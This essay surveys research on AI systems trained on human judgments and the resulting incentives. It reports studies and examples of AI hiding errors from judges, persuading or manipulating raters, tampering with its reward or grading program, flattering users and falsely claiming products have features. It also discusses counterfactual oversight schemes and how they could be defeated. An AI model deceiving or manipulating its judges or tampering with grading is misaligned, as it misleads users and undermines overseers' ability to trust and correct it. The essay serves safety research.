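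*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example. A system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. The system gains nothing over two steps but 100 over three, so if it maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

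Armstrong and O'Rourke insisted that an oracle's reward should depend only on the current episode, so that it gains nothing by changing Bob's later ratings. The oracle can still gain by persuading the judge, who reads the answer and gives the verdict within the same episode. Carroll and colleagues find that if Bob rates the first conspiracy theory after it has converted him, the AI gains by influencing him even in a single step. They compare this to standard RLHF, in which people rate an answer after reading it.

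Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warned of this before training chatbots on people's ratings was common practice. It noted that human feedback might teach an oracle concepts that nobody could write down as rules, but that it also teaches "the skills and usefulness of social engineering", because the oracle most needs to model the people who give the rewards. An AI that learns to predict a judge's verdicts also learns a good deal about which wording would change them.

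### Learning a goal from people who can be influenced

The same problem arises when an AI uses feedback to learn what its goal should be. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for an AI inappropriately influencing the feedback that shapes its reward. Under the paper's definition, an AI has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. A judge's approval raises the AI's reward by design, so the AI has an instrumental goal to cause that approval if it can.

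Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, asked what a learning process would need for tampering to be impossible. They call a process uninfluenceable if the AI's actions can reveal the right goal but cannot determine it. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Here R is a possible goal, h is everything the AI has done and seen, and the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. Each world has its own probabilities for which goal is right, and the AI's actions don't change them. Experience can only change how likely the AI thinks each world is.

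Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 points against 1 for medicine. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. This process is riggable, meaning that the AI's actions can shift the expected result.

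An AI can sometimes gain by influencing how its goal is chosen, even when the process isn't riggable. Suppose an AI is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide both which colour it plays and which colour it should want to win. Before the toss, the AI can arrange to want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process isn't riggable, but the AI now gets its reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

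In a small simulated version of the career example, the AI lost 0.1 points for each step. An AI that knew its mother would say "banker" still walked over to ask her, because only her actual answer could make banking its official goal. It scored 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the AI avoided them and took the money. Because it had never asked, its goal remained officially undecided, and it gave itself 4.9 points. Its score was −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it. An AI system that can choose which reviewer sees its work, or leave an awkward question unasked, has similar options.

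Armstrong and colleagues illustrate a remedy with the example of a goal written in an envelope. An AI told to pursue whatever goal someone will write there an hour from now can write the goal itself. If it is instead told to pursue the goal that someone would have written had the AI never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own. Grading can use the same idea by having the judge reach a verdict without seeing the AI's answer.

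An unriggable process is less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues discuss another uninfluenceable design, in which the AI treats feedback as evidence about a fixed goal that it cannot see. Such an AI has no incentive to corrupt the evidence, but it may have an incentive to gather more, and they mention forceful interrogation of the user as one way to do so. The design also relies on the designers' assumptions about how people's feedback relates to what they want. If those assumptions are wrong, the AI can draw the wrong conclusion from honest feedback.

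### Judges who see only part of what happened

People often judge work they haven't seen in full. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an assistant that installs software while the judge sees only a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log, so when no message appears, the judge can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. A judge who usually assumes the more innocent explanation will prefer a hidden failure to a visible one, and training on that judge's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors.

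In their second example, a successful installation produces no message, and a suspicious judge assumes that the assistant skipped it. The assistant can write a long report to show that the installation worked. The judge would rather not read the report, but rates the assistant higher when it is included.

Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparing an AI's true value to the judge with its apparent value, meaning what the judge believes it is worth based on the part they can see. The overestimation error is how far apparent value exceeds true value, and the underestimation error is how far it falls below. The researchers compare the trained AI with the best possible one, averaging over everything each might do.

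- Deceptive inflation means that the judge overestimates the trained AI more than the best one, and that the trained AI has a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification means that the judge underestimates the trained AI less than the best one, and that the trained AI has a lower true value.

For example, suppose the best possible answer is worth 8 points to the judge, but the judge would rate it 6. Another version, padded with proof of how carefully the AI worked, is worth 7 and would be rated 7. Training on the judge's ratings favours the padded answer. This is an example of overjustification, because the judge's estimate is now correct but the judge gets an answer worth one point less.

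They prove that if training on verdicts leads away from the best possible behaviour, at least one of these failures must appear. Apparent value minus true value always equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. An AI that gets the best ratings from the judge but isn't truly best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best possible AI, so the gap between the two values is larger. That AI must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with lower true value is overjustification.

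Scott Emmons, who worked on the theorem, illustrated it with household chores in the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who wants to go out and play sweeps debris under the couch so that the house looks cleaner than it is. Or the child carries a broom through the living room, where the parents are watching television, just so that they will see it. This detour makes the work take longer and interrupts the parents, who didn't want to be interrupted.

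The theorem assumes that training has unlimited comparisons to learn from, that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, and that the judge tends to choose whichever option seems more valuable. Under these assumptions the result is exact, but it doesn't predict how large either failure will be. The result also depends on the judge not knowing how the AI behaves. A judge who knew that three in ten clean logs from this assistant hid a failure could discount every clean log accordingly. Lang and colleagues show that if the judge had perfect knowledge of this kind and reasoned perfectly, average apparent value would equal average true value, but they consider such a judge unrealistic.

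A training system could instead try to allow for what the judge believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the system accounted for their mistake, it could treat their approval as evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball. Lang and colleagues tried a correction of this kind in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. It found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction cannot recover preferences that the verdicts never revealed. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, no number of verdicts will show how much the judge would mind the suppression.

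### What if the judge is someone else?

One objection is that the person who asks a question often doesn't set the grade, and may never grade any answers. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), developers train models on feedback from people, automated judges, and reward models, which learn to imitate people's ratings.

Having someone other than the user grade the answer removes part of the problem. Suppose a gardener asks about frost, and a hired judge in another city rates the answer instead of the gardener. The AI then gains nothing from the gardener's relief at hearing that the seedlings are safe, and it has no reason to make the gardener easier to please next month.

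But the hired judge doesn't know whether it froze. If somebody had checked a thermometer, the question would have resolved without a judge. The judge may well prefer an answer that sounds confident and is clearly explained, so the AI gains by predicting and persuading the judge. The gardener then reads an answer in the same style. A style that persuades the judge will often persuade the gardener too, and in that case the gardener is misled even though the reward has nothing to do with gardeners.

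The asker's opinion can also influence the grade through the judge. A judge told to rate how helpful the user would find an answer has to guess what the user would like to hear. A reward model trained on ratings from people who enjoyed agreement will reward agreement even when none of those people are present. Its parameters usually stay fixed while the AI trains against it, so the AI's answers can't change how the reward model scores later ones. But the AI can try thousands of answers on it and keep exploiting any weakness it finds.

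Some companies also collect ratings from users, which makes the asker the judge again. Lang and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that users could give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages it had read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on that feedback.

### When a person's own judgment is the standard

For some questions, a person's judgment may be exactly what the answer should match. Whether faster relief is worth the risk of back surgery depends on what the patient cares about, and no measurement could prove the patient wrong about that. The patient's verdict is the outcome itself rather than a substitute for a missing one. An AI that predicts what this patient would decide after learning the evidence is doing what the patient asked.

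The objection works well against the worry about prediction, but persuasion is harder to detect when a person settles the question. If an AI persuades a judge that a false claim is true, someone may still find out that it is false. But an AI that persuades a patient to want an operation has changed the patient's wishes, so its advice matches what the patient now really wants.

An answer informs a person's judgment if they change their mind because they learned something true and relevant, and manufactures it if they change their mind because of wording, pressure or an omission. A rough test is to tell the person what the answer left out and why the AI chose its words, then see whether they still hold the same view. For example, suppose an AI truthfully tells a patient that surgery brings faster relief but omits that long-term results are similar without it. If the patient agrees to surgery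 and then reconsiders on learning this, the answer manufactured that agreement.

The distinction isn't always this clear. A patient who hears about relief before risk may choose differently from one who hears the same facts in the other order, and because every answer has to put something first, there may be no neutral version to compare them with.

Carroll and colleagues show that relying on a person's judgment from one particular time doesn't help much. In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant maximises her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage her. Alice ends up content with her diet, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Sticking to a person's original wishes can also go badly. In another example, Derek's greatest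 ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he dislikes once he is living it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgment counts. Each either allowed some influence that people might well object to or was so cautious that it ruled out useful help. Under the strictest, the AI's influence is acceptable only if every version of the person, before and after, would like the result at least as much as what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that standard. They also found that the same ratings could make the influence seem welcome if the story behind them changed. If the ratings had come from a student who hated a subject until a tutor taught him to enjoy it, many people would side with his later self. So you can't tell from the ratings alone whether a judgment was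 informed or manufactured. Someone would have to look at how the person came to hold it, and an AI whose reward depended on that assessment could gain by persuading the assessor.

### From incentive to behaviour

The calculations above describe the answers that would score best, but a model may never learn to give them. It learns from the answers it produces during training, so a form of persuasion that it never tries is never rewarded. Everitt and colleagues stress that their causal diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow shows only that one thing could affect another. They also expect these incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them.

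With the judge who was right 90 percent of the time, copying the judge's opinion gained only 0.0016 per question. Even if a developer scored both reports against the same verdicts, it would take roughly two thousand verdicts to distinguish that difference from chance. The gain from persuasion, about 0.18, would be detectable in around ten. If both kinds of answer appear early in training, the model is likely to learn persuasion much faster.

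The judge's habits determine which behaviour is rewarded. In the software example, hiding errors becomes less attractive as the judge grows more suspicious of logs with no message. Lang and colleagues calculated the level of suspicion at which hiding errors should stop helping the assistant, and their simulated assistant switched to leaving errors visible at that level. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, similarly argues that the bias in preference comparisons determines whether training on them makes a model more or less sycophantic. Raters who consistently marked down flattery would therefore produce a model that flatters less.

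An AI can behave deceptively without planning to. Emmons explained that his group's definition of deceptive behaviour doesn't depend on what the AI knows or intends. If hiding errors happens to get better ratings, trial and error can reinforce the habit even in a system that has no model of the judge. A model's answers may therefore mislead even if its developer finds no sign of scheming.

Extending the period a reward covers can make a system's behavior better or worse. It made converting Bob worthwhile, but Carroll and colleagues also describe a recommender system that shows people clickbait because its reward counts only the next click. Users gradually lose trust in the recommendations and click less. If the reward also covers that later period, the system gets more reward by leaving out the clickbait.

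## Does it help if the judge never sees the AI's answer?

An answer can't persuade a judge who never reads it. The counterfactual oracle relies on the same fact, but it needs an outcome to arrive while its answer stays hidden. For a question without an outcome, a developer can use a blind verdict, which a judge reaches without having seen the AI's answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Someone asks a question, and the AI answers it.
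2. A computer locks the answer away and makes a random draw. Usually the draw releases the answer to the asker, and the AI gets no grade for it.
3. Occasionally the draw keeps the answer locked. A person then works on the same question without the AI's help and records a verdict.
4. A simple program compares the verdict with the locked answer. The closer they are, the higher the grade.

In the earlier example, persuasive wording raised the chance that a judge would endorse a claim from 40 to 95 percent. If the judge never sees the AI's answer, that chance stays at 40 percent, so a report of 0.95 scores −0.54 instead of −0.0475. The AI can no longer gain by persuasion, but it still scores best by reporting the judge's 0.40 chance of endorsing the claim rather than its own estimate of 0.70.

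### Counterfactual oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar scheme in *human in the counterfactual loop*. One of his examples is a system that buys and sells assets. A rule such as "buy whatever will be worth more tomorrow" can go wrong if a court freezes the asset or the purchase causes a political row, and nobody can list every such case in advance. A person could approve each purchase, but people are slow and expensive. Whenever Christiano's system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin and consults a person only if the coin lands heads, perhaps 0.001 percent of the time. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin landed heads.

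Because consultations are rare, each one can be thorough. If a panel spent 100 hours on every consultation, the average would still be less than four seconds of work per decision. Christiano suggested that an accurate prediction of such a panel might be better than a real person in the loop, who would have to decide quickly. He argued for still consulting real people because they need the practice and the system needs examples to learn from. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* records a recommended grant of 50,000 dollars for him to study the idea.

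In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compared counterfactual oversight with the usual practice, in which developers label some examples, train a system on them and then release it. After release, the system may meet cases unlike those examples. With counterfactual oversight, developers label a random selection of the real cases, which they choose only after the system has answered. If the system can't predict which cases they will choose, it can't give careful answers to those cases alone. If it does well on the labeled cases, it should do about as well on the rest.

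That guarantee is much weaker for rare disasters. If a system makes a terrible mistake on one question in 10,000, and people judge one question in 100, a judge will come across such a mistake about once in a million questions. Users will get the other 99 of every 100 such mistakes.

Random selection doesn't hide the AI's answer from the judge. Christiano described the system as trying to do what an evaluator would rate highly, and an evaluator has to read a finished answer to rate it. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the other condition, which he called independent labelling. The judge may study the question, but the AI's answer must stay isolated until the judge has recorded a verdict. Dai also wanted the system to keep learning after its release so that it could adapt to changing circumstances,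 though he warned that it might perform very badly while adapting.

### Why Dai changed his mind

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Dai first wrote that it couldn't happen under these conditions, because only a simple program would ever receive a judged answer, and that program would only measure a distance.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that this program runs on a physical computer in the same world as the AI, so the AI might be able to affect its grade by means other than giving an answer close to the verdict. Turner argued that making the program hard to hack is like making a box hard to escape from, because the developer is still running "a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

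Dai replied that the risk at least seemed smaller than when people grade answers they have read. Christiano added that gradient descent, the standard training method, wouldn't push a model towards hacking the program. He thought the danger lay in inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the goal its training was meant to give it.

Dai then imagined two models. One tries to match the verdict, and the other tries to make the computer record a match. Until one of them gets a chance to tamper with the computer, they give the same answers and earn the same grades, so nobody can tell from the grades which one the training has produced. Dai later noticed that even the first model could match the verdict by changing it, if it found a way to reach the judge. A safe model would have to try to match the verdict while ignoring any influence it had over the judge's decision. Dai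 called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and added a note to his post saying that he had changed his mind.

The AI could also gain reward through later verdicts, because people who read its released answers this month may judge it next month. Whether training produces an AI that acts to improve next month's grades depends partly on the algorithm. A commenter, Ofer, imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. If it ran for long enough, it would tend to end up with a model that had secured its own future successes. Ofer later decided that the argument didn't apply to gradient descent, though it might apply to algorithms that imitate evolution. Christiano said that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising reward within each episode. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, still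 found it plausible that models would look beyond the current episode, perhaps because such models are simpler.

Turner seems right that hiding the answer from the judge doesn't guarantee that an AI can't influence the verdict. But if the AI can't attack the computer that grades it, hiding the answer still removes the easiest way to influence the verdict.

### A contest for good questions

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for useful questions that people could safely ask a counterfactual or low-bandwidth oracle. Before the deadline, Armstrong complained that some entrants clearly hadn't understood how the oracles worked, and reminded them that every question had to come with "some automated way of checking the Oracle's answer".

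Some entrants chose questions that resolve. One wanted forecasts for questions on Metaculus, to be scored by the site's points system. Another wanted a proof of a famous theorem, to be checked by a program. A third wanted software to estimate how long mice with cancer would live, and planned to test it on 100 mice whose lifespans were already recorded. Several people asked for the answer to a hard question, such as which global risk is neglected, and suggested nothing to compare the answer with.

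Armstrong announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020). He thought the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle used it to speed up difficult human work, by having it predict what people would have achieved if they had done it themselves. Dai won the $350 prize for suggestions of this kind.

One of Dai's entries asked the oracle to predict the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, over some future period. If an erasure hides the prediction, the forum's members write and vote as usual, and a program then compares the prediction with the posts that earned the most karma (points from readers). Without an erasure, the members can read the predicted posts straight away. Dai thought this was probably safe, because they would see only posts like the ones they would have written anyway.

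This replaces "How can we make AI safe?", which may never resolve, with a question that resolves on a known date. But karma is also a human judgment, and voters may prefer a persuasive post with a subtle mistake to a dull, correct one. The oracle can't influence the voters, but it scores best by predicting the posts they upvote. The oracle therefore gains nothing by inventing a misleading argument, but it gets full credit for reproducing one that people would have written and liked.

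In another of his entries, Dai suggested having a low-bandwidth oracle pick the most overlooked comment on a forum. Judges would read that comment along with a few random ones, without knowing which the oracle had picked, and say how much karma each deserved. They would see the oracle's choice, but the oracle couldn't influence its wording because someone else had already written it. This lets judges recognise a good idea they might never have had themselves, as long as someone has posted it on the forum.

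### Giving the blind judge some help

Hubinger's entry tried to get better verdicts by letting the judge consult the oracle. He based it on iterated amplification and distillation, Christiano's proposal for training an AI to imitate a person who has help from the AI itself. Suppose someone asks whether a city should build a tram line. If an erasure hides the oracle's answer, a person works on the question and can ask the oracle about construction costs or likely passenger numbers, but not about the tram line as a whole. The oracle's penalty is

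d(H(Q | M), M(Q)).

Here M(Q) is the oracle's locked answer to the question Q, H(Q | M) is the answer from the person who had the oracle's help with other questions, and d is the distance between the two.

The person never sees the locked answer, but does read the oracle's answers to the smaller questions. Dai wondered whether the oracle might word those answers to make the person's conclusion easier to predict. Christiano replied that an oracle that cares only about its grade on the current question gains nothing by doing this, and that one that cares about its other grades would be a problem even without the smaller questions. He also distrusted arguments about what a reward-seeking oracle would do, and preferred to ask what kind of model the training would produce. Armstrong gave Hubinger and Christiano $50 each, for the idea and the critique.

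Hubinger considered grading the oracle only when erasures had hidden its answers to the smaller questions too. If an erasure happens once in a hundred questions, a question and three smaller ones would all have erasures only once in 100 million attempts. Dai pointed out that people would also have to do the work at every level themselves, which soon becomes impossible as the questions multiply.

Another participant described an answer that would defeat the scheme. The oracle would respond to every question with the same argument, so convincing that anyone who read it would give it as their own answer. A judge deciding about the tram line might ask about construction costs, read the argument, and repeat it as the verdict. The verdict would match the locked answer, although nobody would have learned anything about trams. The example assumes an extraordinarily persuasive argument, but it shows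 that a judge who takes advice from the AI is no longer blind to its answer.

### Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 trial of the same idea with people in the AI's place. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe's. Forecasters predicted how accurate she would consider each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes, and their pay depended on the accuracy of their predictions. They didn't know which claims she would examine, so they had reason to try on all ten.

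Van Nostrand then drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours on them. She hadn't seen the predictions, but she had the sources and facts the forecasters had posted, with their opinions removed. Afterwards she read everything and was allowed to change her verdicts, but changed none.

One group of forecasters had 19 members, recruited through a mailing list of people interested in forecasting. Their average prediction scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic rule, roughly the score for giving a 70 percent chance to an event that then happens. The other group, paid workers from an online platform, scored about −4, close to the score for giving it 5 percent. Van Nostrand's own guesses, after three minutes on each claim, also scored about −4.

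The comparison between the groups is shaky. The online workers spent less effort and didn't know whose verdicts they were predicting. There were only eight verdicts, and the groups' 95 percent confidence bands overlapped during most of the trial. But the trial shows that a small group can sometimes predict one person's considered judgments much better than that person's own first guesses do.

A group prediction cost about 20 percent more than asking Van Nostrand directly, and a dollar spent on the mailing-list group reduced uncertainty about 72 percent as much as a dollar spent on her. The organisers hoped to do better with more claims. If forecasters predict a hundred claims and Van Nostrand judges ten, she does no more work than before, but the prize money has to grow to keep the forecasters interested in every claim.

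The trial measured how well people predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts, but nobody checked those verdicts against an independent record of the truth. Forecasters could also influence her through the sources they posted. A forecaster who expected her to reject a claim could post only the evidence against it. The organisers acknowledged that predictions could be self-fulfilling in this way. Their filter removed opinions but could not restore evidence that a forecaster had left out.

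### Can a machine predict slow judgments?

Careful verdicts take a long time to collect. In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the research organisation Ought said that a single judgment may take five hours of reading and discussion, while machine learning usually needs many examples. Ought wanted to train fast systems to predict what people would conclude after long thought, using many quick judgments and only a few slow ones.

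*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested this on about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some participants answered questions that required rough numerical estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others judged whether politicians' statements were true and could search the web. For each question, they gave a probability within 15 or 30 seconds and could revise it twice over the next few minutes. The researchers then tried to predict the final probabilities.

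The errors below are average squared distances from what people finally said, so lower is better.

| Method of prediction | Numerical estimates | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 50 percent | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Give the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Give the average probability people assign to true or false claims, knowing which this is | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| Best model without access to the truth | 0.098 | 0.123 |

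A system that gave the correct answer to every question with full confidence did much worse than one that always answered 50 percent, because people hedge and make mistakes. Having the correct answers helped only if the system also allowed for people's usual doubts. An AI trained on verdicts like these would learn to sound as unsure as its judges, even when it had good grounds for more confidence.

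The best model improved on constant guesses of 50 percent by about 29 percent on the estimates and 10 percent on the political statements. It combined other people's judgments of the same question and ignored the question's wording, so it could not have helped with a question that nobody had judged. Evans and colleagues considered their data unsuitable for further tests because the slow judgments were too similar to the fast ones, differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and there were too few questions (under 2,500 of each kind) for a model to learn what made a question hard. These were small models from 2018, so their difficulty with wording is weak evidence about what current language models could do.

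### Matching the judge, mistakes included

Even a perfect predictor of blind verdicts can do no better than the judge. Christiano presented this as protection, because a system with a strong predictor fails only where the predictor errs or where human oversight would have failed too. But if a specialist working alone would blame a patient's back pain on a worn disc, the AI gets a higher grade for blaming the disc, even when it has good evidence that the hip is at fault. An imperfect predictor could make things worse. Dai worried that an AI's approximation of a human judge might resemble a person with different values.

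The organisers of the Van Nostrand trial suggested asking forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions. A forecaster who accurately predicts Van Nostrand's verdicts but disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. The disagreement could show her what to reconsider, but her verdict can't settle which of them is right.

Comparing two texts is much harder than comparing two probabilities. "The operation will probably help" and "The operation will probably not help" differ by one word, while "Surgery is likely to bring relief" means much the same as the first but shares hardly any words with it. A program that counts shared words would pair the opposites. A language model would probably recognise which two agree, but using one means that a judge reads the AI's answer again. Dai noted that the oracle might find text that attacks the model measuring similarity, in which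 case developers might need a cruder measure.

A similarity score can also favour answers that no judge would give. Suppose half of all specialists would firmly recommend operating and the other half would firmly recommend waiting. If a program gives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, either recommendation scores 0.5 on average. A vague discussion of both options, with a similarity of 0.6 to each, scores 0.6, so the patient gets a vague answer even though every specialist would have given a clear one.

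### Judges who have already read other AI answers

Hiding one answer from the judge doesn't remove the influence of other AI answers. A commenter on Dai's post raised this problem for groups that each run their own counterfactual oracle, like the two companies forecasting semiconductor prices. It also arises when a specialist who has spent a year reading AI answers about back pain has to give an unaided opinion on it. If those answers shared a mistake, the specialist may repeat it, and an AI that makes the same mistake will then get a good grade. This can happen even if no AI gains anything by influencing future judges.

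Asking several judges helps less when they have all read the same thing. *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that a shared summary of a paper makes reviewers' errors more correlated than if each relied on their own reading. If nine judges are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70 percent when they all make the same mistakes.

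Armstrong gave $150, the largest of his contest's smaller prizes, to a participant called cousin_it for describing a more extreme case. Suppose an oracle in January predicts what people will write in June, when they are reading another oracle's predictions of what people will write in December. The January prediction can then contain material from December. If a hostile AI is writing messages by December, its words could reach readers in January, even though each oracle only made an accurate prediction.

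### Explanations that no judge would think of

Hiding the AI's answer from the judge works worst when the AI has found something new. Suppose an AI reads a closed restaurant's accounts and discovers that the owner entered a loan as income, which hid two years of losses. A judge who works alone for ten hours may miss the entry and conclude that the rent caused the closure. The program then compares the two explanations and gives the AI a low grade. Hubinger's scheme could help only if the judge happened to ask the oracle about the right account.

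The judge could check the entry in five minutes if someone showed it to them. But they would then be reading the AI's account of why the restaurant failed, and a false account built around a real entry might be just as convincing.

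## Does it help to wait before judging?

A judge who has read the AI's answer may still catch its mistakes by waiting. Suppose an AI tells the restaurant's owner that the rent alone sank the business. If the owner reopens somewhere with lower rent and loses money again, that loss is a reason to doubt the explanation, however well the AI wrote it. The gardener could likewise rate a frost forecast the next morning, after looking at the seedlings, instead of right after reading it.

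If judges wait before grading, advice that pleases people and then disappoints them should get lower grades. But the AI's reward then depends on everything that happens before the grading, including any change the answer has made to the judge.

### Rating a purchase before and after learning how it turned out

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate advice as soon as they get it are rating their own forecast of how it will turn out. The advice shapes that forecast, so training on the ratings teaches a model to make people optimistic. People who rate the advice after they know the outcome don't need to forecast it.

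They tested this in a simulated shop. A customer wants one feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. A table that only the chatbot can see lists each product's price and eight features. Small language models played the chatbot, while a larger one played the customer, worked out what happened after the purchase, and judged pairs of conversations. One chatbot learned from judgments made straight after the customer's decision, and another from judgments made after the customer had found out, for example, whether the product had the feature.

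The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature they wanted. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate judgments, one chatbot had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but an average benefit of −0.71, so at least 71 percent of its customers must have bought a product without the feature they wanted. With hindsight, the second chatbot had an average rating of 0.41 and an average benefit of 0.18. In one conversation, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The first chatbot claimed that two did, and the second correctly said that none did.

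Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding, and again after the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

| How the chatbot was trained | First rating (1 to 5) | Later rating | Average benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgments with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

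The first ratings were nearly the same, even though the chatbots differed greatly in how well they served people. But the researchers already had the right answer in a table and showed part of it to the judge, so nobody had to wait for a television to arrive. Without such a table, a simulator has to guess what would happen. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator can guess without reading the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to mislead it. The benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the chatbot's own model replaced the larger simulator. The judge has read the conversation, though, so a chatbot could still gain by convincing a customer that 8K resolution never mattered.

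People who didn't buy anything had no new information when they gave their second rating. If a chatbot talks a customer out of a television that would have suited them perfectly, the customer may still leave content, and the benefit score is 0, the same as if they had wisely turned down a bad one.

Liang and colleagues also worked out how much a judge can miss by stopping after N steps. If the benefit at each step lies between a and b, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, later events can change the comparison between two policies by at most

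γᴺ⁺¹(b − a) / (1 − γ).

With benefits between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, that limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50, out of a possible total of 10. The limit shrinks because later steps count for less. A patient who cares as much about trouble in thirty years as trouble next month has a γ of 1, and the formula then gives no limit.

### Reading people's reactions

Some work in 2026 has used real or simulated users' reactions as a form of hindsight. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) waits only for the user's next message. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the method compares how likely the model is to produce each part of its answer with and without the complaint in its context. Training then discourages the parts that the complaint made less likely. The next message can reveal that an answer ignored an instruction, but it usually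 comes too soon to reveal that advice led someone to take the wrong job.

Reactions can also mislead. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small shopping model that learned each night from the day's attempts. The simulated users behaved somewhat like real ones, and some thanked the model for its effort but left without what they wanted. When an automated judge used the users' reactions to decide which attempts had succeeded, two of five runs reached scores of 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered, because the judge had counted one to three polite goodbyes as successes. Runs that learned from the true outcomes averaged 62.

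Someone who has acted on advice can still sincerely misjudge it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 interactions that Claude's users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might have distorted their beliefs, values or actions. Approval was well below average when users had already acted, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted, and some wrote that they regretted it instantly. But approval was above average when users had come to believe something false. Most of the people who had acted on false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, still held them.

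Approval was low after regretted actions partly because the researchers often identified those cases by the regret itself. They also saw only one conversation at a time. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who gets an angry reply from a partner learns that their message was a mistake, while someone whom an AI has convinced that the neighbours are spying on them may take an angry reply as further proof.

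*ReLiveGym* (2026) has agents act through weeks of replayed real events. After each simulated day, the agent gets a note listing its earlier commitments, how things turned out, and statistics such as its number of false alarms. Because the events have already happened, the agent can't make its own predictions come true. Replaying events gives a developer weeks of hindsight, but only on matters that somebody has recorded.

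### A year between the answer and the grade

Armstrong and O'Rourke's research-funding scheme uses delay to handle a question that has no obvious right answer even after the wait. In the version described in Armstrong's contest announcement, *Contest*, the funder waits a year before deciding whether the oracle's choice did better than the random one. That decision can be a matter of opinion, so the oracle can be useful even if nobody can write down what makes research good.

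The oracle writes no argument, but its choice can affect the verdict. For example, the list might include a dull study of bridge corrosion and a glamorous battery project.

| Project | Chance of beating a random project if the oracle says nothing | Chance of winning the verdict if the oracle recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge corrosion | 70% | 75% |
| Battery | 55% | 85% |

The oracle does best by recommending the battery. Some of the battery's extra 30 points may reflect real improvement, because a recommendation attracts good staff. The rest may come from a funder who wants to believe that following the advice was right. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. They recommend questions of this kind, but this one does not qualify. They write that the worst questions are those where the oracle can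 make an unlikely result likely just by naming it.

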